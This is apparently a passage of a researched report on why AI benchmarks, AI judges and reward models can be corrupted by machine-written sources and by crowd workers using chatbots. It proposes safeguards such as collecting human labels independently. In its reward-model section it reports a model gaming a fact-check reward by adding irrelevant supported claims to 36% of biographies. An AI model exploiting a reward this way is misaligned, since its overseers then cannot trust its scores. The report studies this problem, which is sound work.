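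An automatic checker that searches the current web will find new errors and corrections as people publish them, so the same answer can receive different scores on different days. One such checker, VeriScore, compares each claim with ten web search results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used it to compare five published methods for training models to be more accurate. They found that the choice of evidence source changed the results more than any of the methods did. A researcher who compared scores from two checkers with different evidence sources could mistake the effect of the source for an improvement in the model.

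A live checker may retrieve a lot of machine-written text. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English web pages collected in July. An estimate for August based on Common Crawl data was higher, at 24%, but it also counts text that AI only edited. Both figures would include accurate pages, and neither measures how often a checker relies on an inaccurate one.

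Language models were poor at ignoring bad sources in 2025. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and had a model write about them in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, fan fiction and anonymous rants. They asked other models factual questions and gave them only an untrustworthy document that contained an answer. They told the models to ignore such documents and admit not knowing. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most failed nearly always, even though all could identify which kinds of source deserved more trust. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the bad one. Current models may do better, but a checker researching an obscure subject may find only the bad page.

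Tests built from the latest Wikidata edits fall between fixed tests and live checkers. Their answers stop changing once researchers publish them, but they come from statements that volunteers have had little time to check. Older statements can be out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an audit of questions about obscure subjects drawn from Wikidata, in which about 75% of the questions about company headquarters had out-of-date answers. Wikidata still placed the electronics company Roku in Los Gatos, which it had left in 2019. It also listed a bronze foundry as the creator of a sculpture by Giacometti. Neglect and misused data fields are enough to explain these errors, so a test can be unreliable even when no chatbot has contributed to its source data.

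### How six wrong answers can reverse a ranking

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether a system shares a test's errors. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and six of its reference answers are wrong because they rely on Wikipedia sentences that a language model wrote. System X answers 90% of all the questions correctly and never repeats the six errors. System Y also answers 90% of the 94 questions with correct reference answers correctly, but on the other six it repeats the error 80% of the time and is right only 10% of the time.

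| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 94 sound questions | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| Right answers on the six bad questions | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Wrong reference answers repeated | 0 | 4.8 |
| True score | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| Measured score | 84.6 | 89.4 |

X is 4.8 points better than Y, but the test ranks Y ahead by the same margin. Y might be a later version of the model that wrote the six sentences, or it might have learned them from Wikipedia during training.

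In general, let b be the share of reference answers that are wrong, a a system's accuracy on the sound questions, and r the rate at which it repeats the wrong reference answers. Then:

measured score = (1 − b) × a + b × r

The formula leaves out how often a system is right on the bad questions, because a right answer to those scores no points. In the example, X would have to be more than 5.1 percentage points better than Y on the sound questions to score higher than Y overall.

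Random errors do less harm. If the six wrong answers were typing errors that no system repeats, a system that answered 90% of questions correctly would score 84.6, and one that answered 85% correctly would score 79.9. Both would lose 6% of their score, and the better system would still rank higher, although chance could reverse a close result. No system could score above 94 on this test without repeating some of the typing errors.

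A human error, such as the "Brazilian aardvark", can also reverse a ranking if models have learned it. A machine-written error carries an extra risk because models from the same family may make the same error even if they have never read the article.

Nobody has measured how often this happens. The contradiction rates in AmbigQA and FEVEROUS make six wrong answers in 100 plausible, but both tests are older than ChatGPT, and the 80% repetition rate in the example is invented. There appears to be no published study that traces a wrong benchmark answer to machine-made text. *LiveSearchBench* would be a good place to start because it records the snapshot behind each question. A researcher could take the questions with wrong answers, find the Wikidata edits that introduced the errors, and ask the editors or check the cited pages to learn whether the errors came from machine-made text. Comparing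 how often different model families repeat each wrong answer would then give the missing value of r.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Many qualities of an AI system's answer, such as whether it is helpful or harmful, cannot be looked up in a database, so developers ask people to judge them. They then use these judgments to train or check programs that evaluate answers. One such program, an AI judge, is a language model that grades other systems' answers. Another, a reward model, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers use its scores to train new models. The people who make these judgments are often crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific.

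In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts and received 46 summaries (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier on earlier human summaries and summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, and recorded the workers' keystrokes. The classifier attributed between 33% and 46% of the summaries to language models, depending on the confidence threshold. It gave the label "human" to all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. The sample was very small, and the task suited a chatbot unusually well. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use chatbots or disabling copy and paste roughly halved it.

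Two newer studies looked at more ordinary tasks. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy and looked for signs of chatbot use such as pasted text. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had more direct evidence. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 consenting Prolific workers and matched them by time to 712,930 submissions.

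| Study | Platform and dates | What it counted | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | Summaries | 33–46% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, July–August 2025 | Survey respondents | Over 80% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Survey respondents | Under 10% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022–February 2026 | Submissions | 1% |

The share of surveys completed by chatbots seems to depend more on the platform than on the year. MTurk also stood out in another study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, in which chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of the MTurk surveys without a person. Sehgal and colleagues found no increase on Prolific over more than three years.

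The 1% figure could be too low because it is based only on ChatGPT histories, and about three-quarters of the workers who donated them also used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high, since all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly and other workers may have used it less.

Workers' own reports of AI use are unreliable. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 other Prolific workers, of whom about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. Only 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI for a study, and a method that hid individual answers gave 14%. But 68% of the observed weekly users had done so. If the surveyed weekly users behaved like the observed ones, at least 43% of everyone surveyed should have answered yes.

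The assistance was also concentrated among a few workers, with 21 of the 408 producing 64% of the affected submissions, or about 217 each. An average dataset would therefore contain little machine-made material, but one in which a few people make thousands of judgements could contain a great deal if any of them were heavy users.

A machine-made judgement can be harder to detect than a machine-written summary. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which contain no prose for a detector to examine, and Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions. The same problem applies to a preference between two AI answers, which is just a click. Workers also had little reason to fear rejection, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions that visibly banned AI.

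None of these studies looks separately at the people AI companies hire to judge their models, but academic researchers use crowd workers for similar tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. The most common purpose, mentioned by 58 of them, was evaluating the output of AI models. Forty-four had noticed machine-written responses. Of these, 25 had excluded such responses, 12 had kept them with a label, and six had kept them without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

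### Why agreement with an AI judge can mislead

Researchers usually check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. The comparison is informative only if people chose those labels without the judge's help.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much AI suggestions change the labels people choose. They asked crowd workers to mark which of 20 themes appeared in 200 quotations from conversations about Covid in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's and could accept or reject them.

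GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's output was the same in both cases, so the entire rise came from differences in the human labels. The score for Meta's Llama rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the city's residents. People working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four quotations. With GPT-4's help, they found it in 19, which tied it for second most common among the personal motives listed.

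The annotators might have been right to accept some suggestions, since the themes were open to interpretation and people often disagreed when they worked alone. If so, the low score of 0.47 would reflect poor human labels, but the rise to 0.79 still would not show that GPT-4 was right. Experts might also resist suggestions better than the crowd workers in this experiment did.

Copying inflates agreement between a person and an AI judge on yes-or-no questions. Suppose the judge is right about 80% of answers, a person working alone is right about 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right 68% of the time and both are wrong 3% of the time, so they agree on 71% of answers. If the person saw the judge's verdict first and accepted it without checking it half the time, agreement would rise to 85.5%, even though the judge had not improved. The person's accuracy would fall to 82.5%.

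Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for copying. If chance agreement is 50%, copying raises kappa in this example from 0.42 to 0.71, which would usually count as substantial agreement.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports a typical check of an AI judge. Six annotators agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71) and with each other 88.9% of the time. This is good evidence for the judge if the annotators worked without seeing its verdicts or using chatbots. If they had used chatbots, both figures could have been just as high.

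Using a judge from a different company solves only part of the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the F1 was 0.62, higher than either model's score against labels from people working alone. Two models can therefore label in similar ways that differ from how people label. If an annotator secretly asks one chatbot, their answers may then look like human confirmation of another's verdicts.

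### How bad labels affect a reward model

Errors in a reward model's training data can reach the models that developers train with it, and the usual check may not reveal them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on preference labels after corrupting some of them. Corrupting between one-sixth and one-third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the standard measure of accuracy. With half of the labels corrupted, picking the answer the reward model scored highest worked no better than picking one at random, even though the reward model's scores kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew.

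By this measure, the 1% rate on Prolific would do little damage, while the 80% rate on MTurk would be well above the dangerous level. The comparison is rough because a chatbot's choice is usually sensible and a corrupted label may not be. A reward model trained on chatbot choices would probably still prefer good answers to bad ones. But it would also learn the chatbot's preferences and blind spots, so it might miss the same mistakes in the systems it is supposed to supervise.

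Human labels are also weak evidence of what people firmly believe. In another of Wu's experiments, people chose between two unfamiliar texts, and Wu secretly swapped some of the choices. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. Asking annotators to confirm their earlier choices would therefore catch few errors, whether a person or a chatbot had introduced them.

Some developers also use automatic fact-checks as a reward, so a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in the check. FactGRPO, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, rewards each claim that the evidence supports, even if the claim is irrelevant to the question. In their reproduction, 36% of the biographies written by the resulting model contained irrelevant claims. No study has yet shown a model learning a machine-written falsehood this way, but a reward that accepts a false page as evidence would encourage the model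 to repeat the page's false claims.

### Asking people first

Researchers can use AI help and still keep human judgements independent by collecting them before showing the AI's suggestions. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators identified clues about a speaker in short texts and saw the model's answer only afterwards. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. When the annotators applied a label, they were usually right, but for many labels they missed about half of the cases. The model found some of these, including an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Because the researchers kept the original labels, they could measure what the annotators and the model had each missed.

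AI help can also bring labels closer to careful human work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of producing preference labels against a set that people had verified. A language model guided by human examples matched that set more often than unaided people did, which is a serious argument against banning AI from labelling. But the paper also recommends strong models for mathematics and code, where annotators may lack expertise. If the annotators relied on such models for the verified set, part of the agreement would again be between one model and another.

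*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that an expert set the grading criteria before seeing any AI suggestions. The expert reads several systems' answers in random order, without the systems' names, and marks the information that a good answer must contain. For a question about avocados, the expert might highlight a passage about criminal gangs in Mexico. A language model may reword the expert's note as a question and then check every answer for that information, but it may not add criteria of its own.

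People would decide what counts as a good answer, and the model would do the repetitive matching. Dietz describes a prototype but does not report testing whether it improves accuracy. The expert takes ideas from the systems' answers, so if every system leaves out something important, the expert may overlook it too. The method works only if the expert reads the answers personally. If experts pasted them into a chatbot and asked what mattered, the records would still show the criteria as human-made.

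### Tests that don't depend on an encyclopedia

Experts can write test questions and take the answers from original sources. For a question about a bridge, a local historian could use a newspaper from the day it opened. These tests are the most direct replacement for a shared knowledge base, but they are expensive. Min and colleagues estimated in 2023 that paying people to check 6,500 model-written biographies would have cost $26,000, even though the checkers would have needed only Wikipedia. Expert tests are therefore likely to be small and to leave out most towns and beetle species. The experts would also need to record how they found each answer, because they could have used a chatbot.

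Cleaning an existing test costs less than building a new one. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) looked for conflicting answers using models with web search and the web pages cited in the original test. It corrected some answers and removed 145 of 1,218 questions at this stage. This method can expose an error that some websites contradict, but it would miss a mistake that every page the models found had copied.

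Another option is to ask questions whose answers don't exist yet, as CAFA does with protein functions, but a model's training data may already contain enough to answer some of them. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed between October and December 2025, after the models' known cut-off dates. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory and compared the models' evidence with the evidence the human fact-checkers had used. Between 17% and 29% of the claims were potentially contaminated, meaning that a model could produce much of the evidence from memory.

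Many new claims repeat old ones, or a reader can settle them by combining older facts. He and colleagues found that contamination raised a model's F1 score by up to 11 points and changed the ranking of systems. Their automatic comparison is approximate, since the embedding methods agreed with human reviewers on only 76% to 82% of a sample. More importantly for shared knowledge bases, somebody still has to establish the answer after the delay. If a chatbot writes it, the answer may still be wrong, even though the delay protected the test from memorisation.

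Researchers know the correct answers in a synthetic world because they made up the facts. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes RIKER, a test built on this principle. A program fills a database with invented people, properties and rents, then uses templates rather than a language model to turn those facts into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same sales agent can appear in all three, so the test can include questions that require several documents. Another program calculates the answers from the database and scores the responses by fixed rules.

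RIKER also asks about people who do not exist in its world, so any specific answer must be invented. Roig tested 33 models. On a collection of about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), one small model invented answers to 96% of the questions about missing people or details, while the lowest rate was 8%. Researchers can generate a new world whenever they suspect that models have memorised the old one. The four models tested on four different worlds kept the same ranking, and the best of them varied by less than 2%.

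The test measures whether a system can find facts in the documents it receives. It doesn't measure the system's knowledge of the real world, or whether it would detect a mistake in a real lease. Roig accepts this limit and describes success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient. The invented documents are also tidier than most archives, because every statement in them matches the database.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check some answers without a human record. A proof checker verifies that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. For programs, researchers run the code on test cases and compare its output with the expected results. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody included, and if a model wrote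 both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

These checks don't cover most of what people look up in an encyclopedia. No proof or simulation can establish when a real bridge opened, whether a building is still standing, or whether a short biography leaves out the most important event in a person's life. For the bridge and the building, test makers could publish a record of the check with each reference answer, as a knowledge base could for its own entries. For the biography, they would need to collect independent judgements from several people and keep the disagreements in the data.
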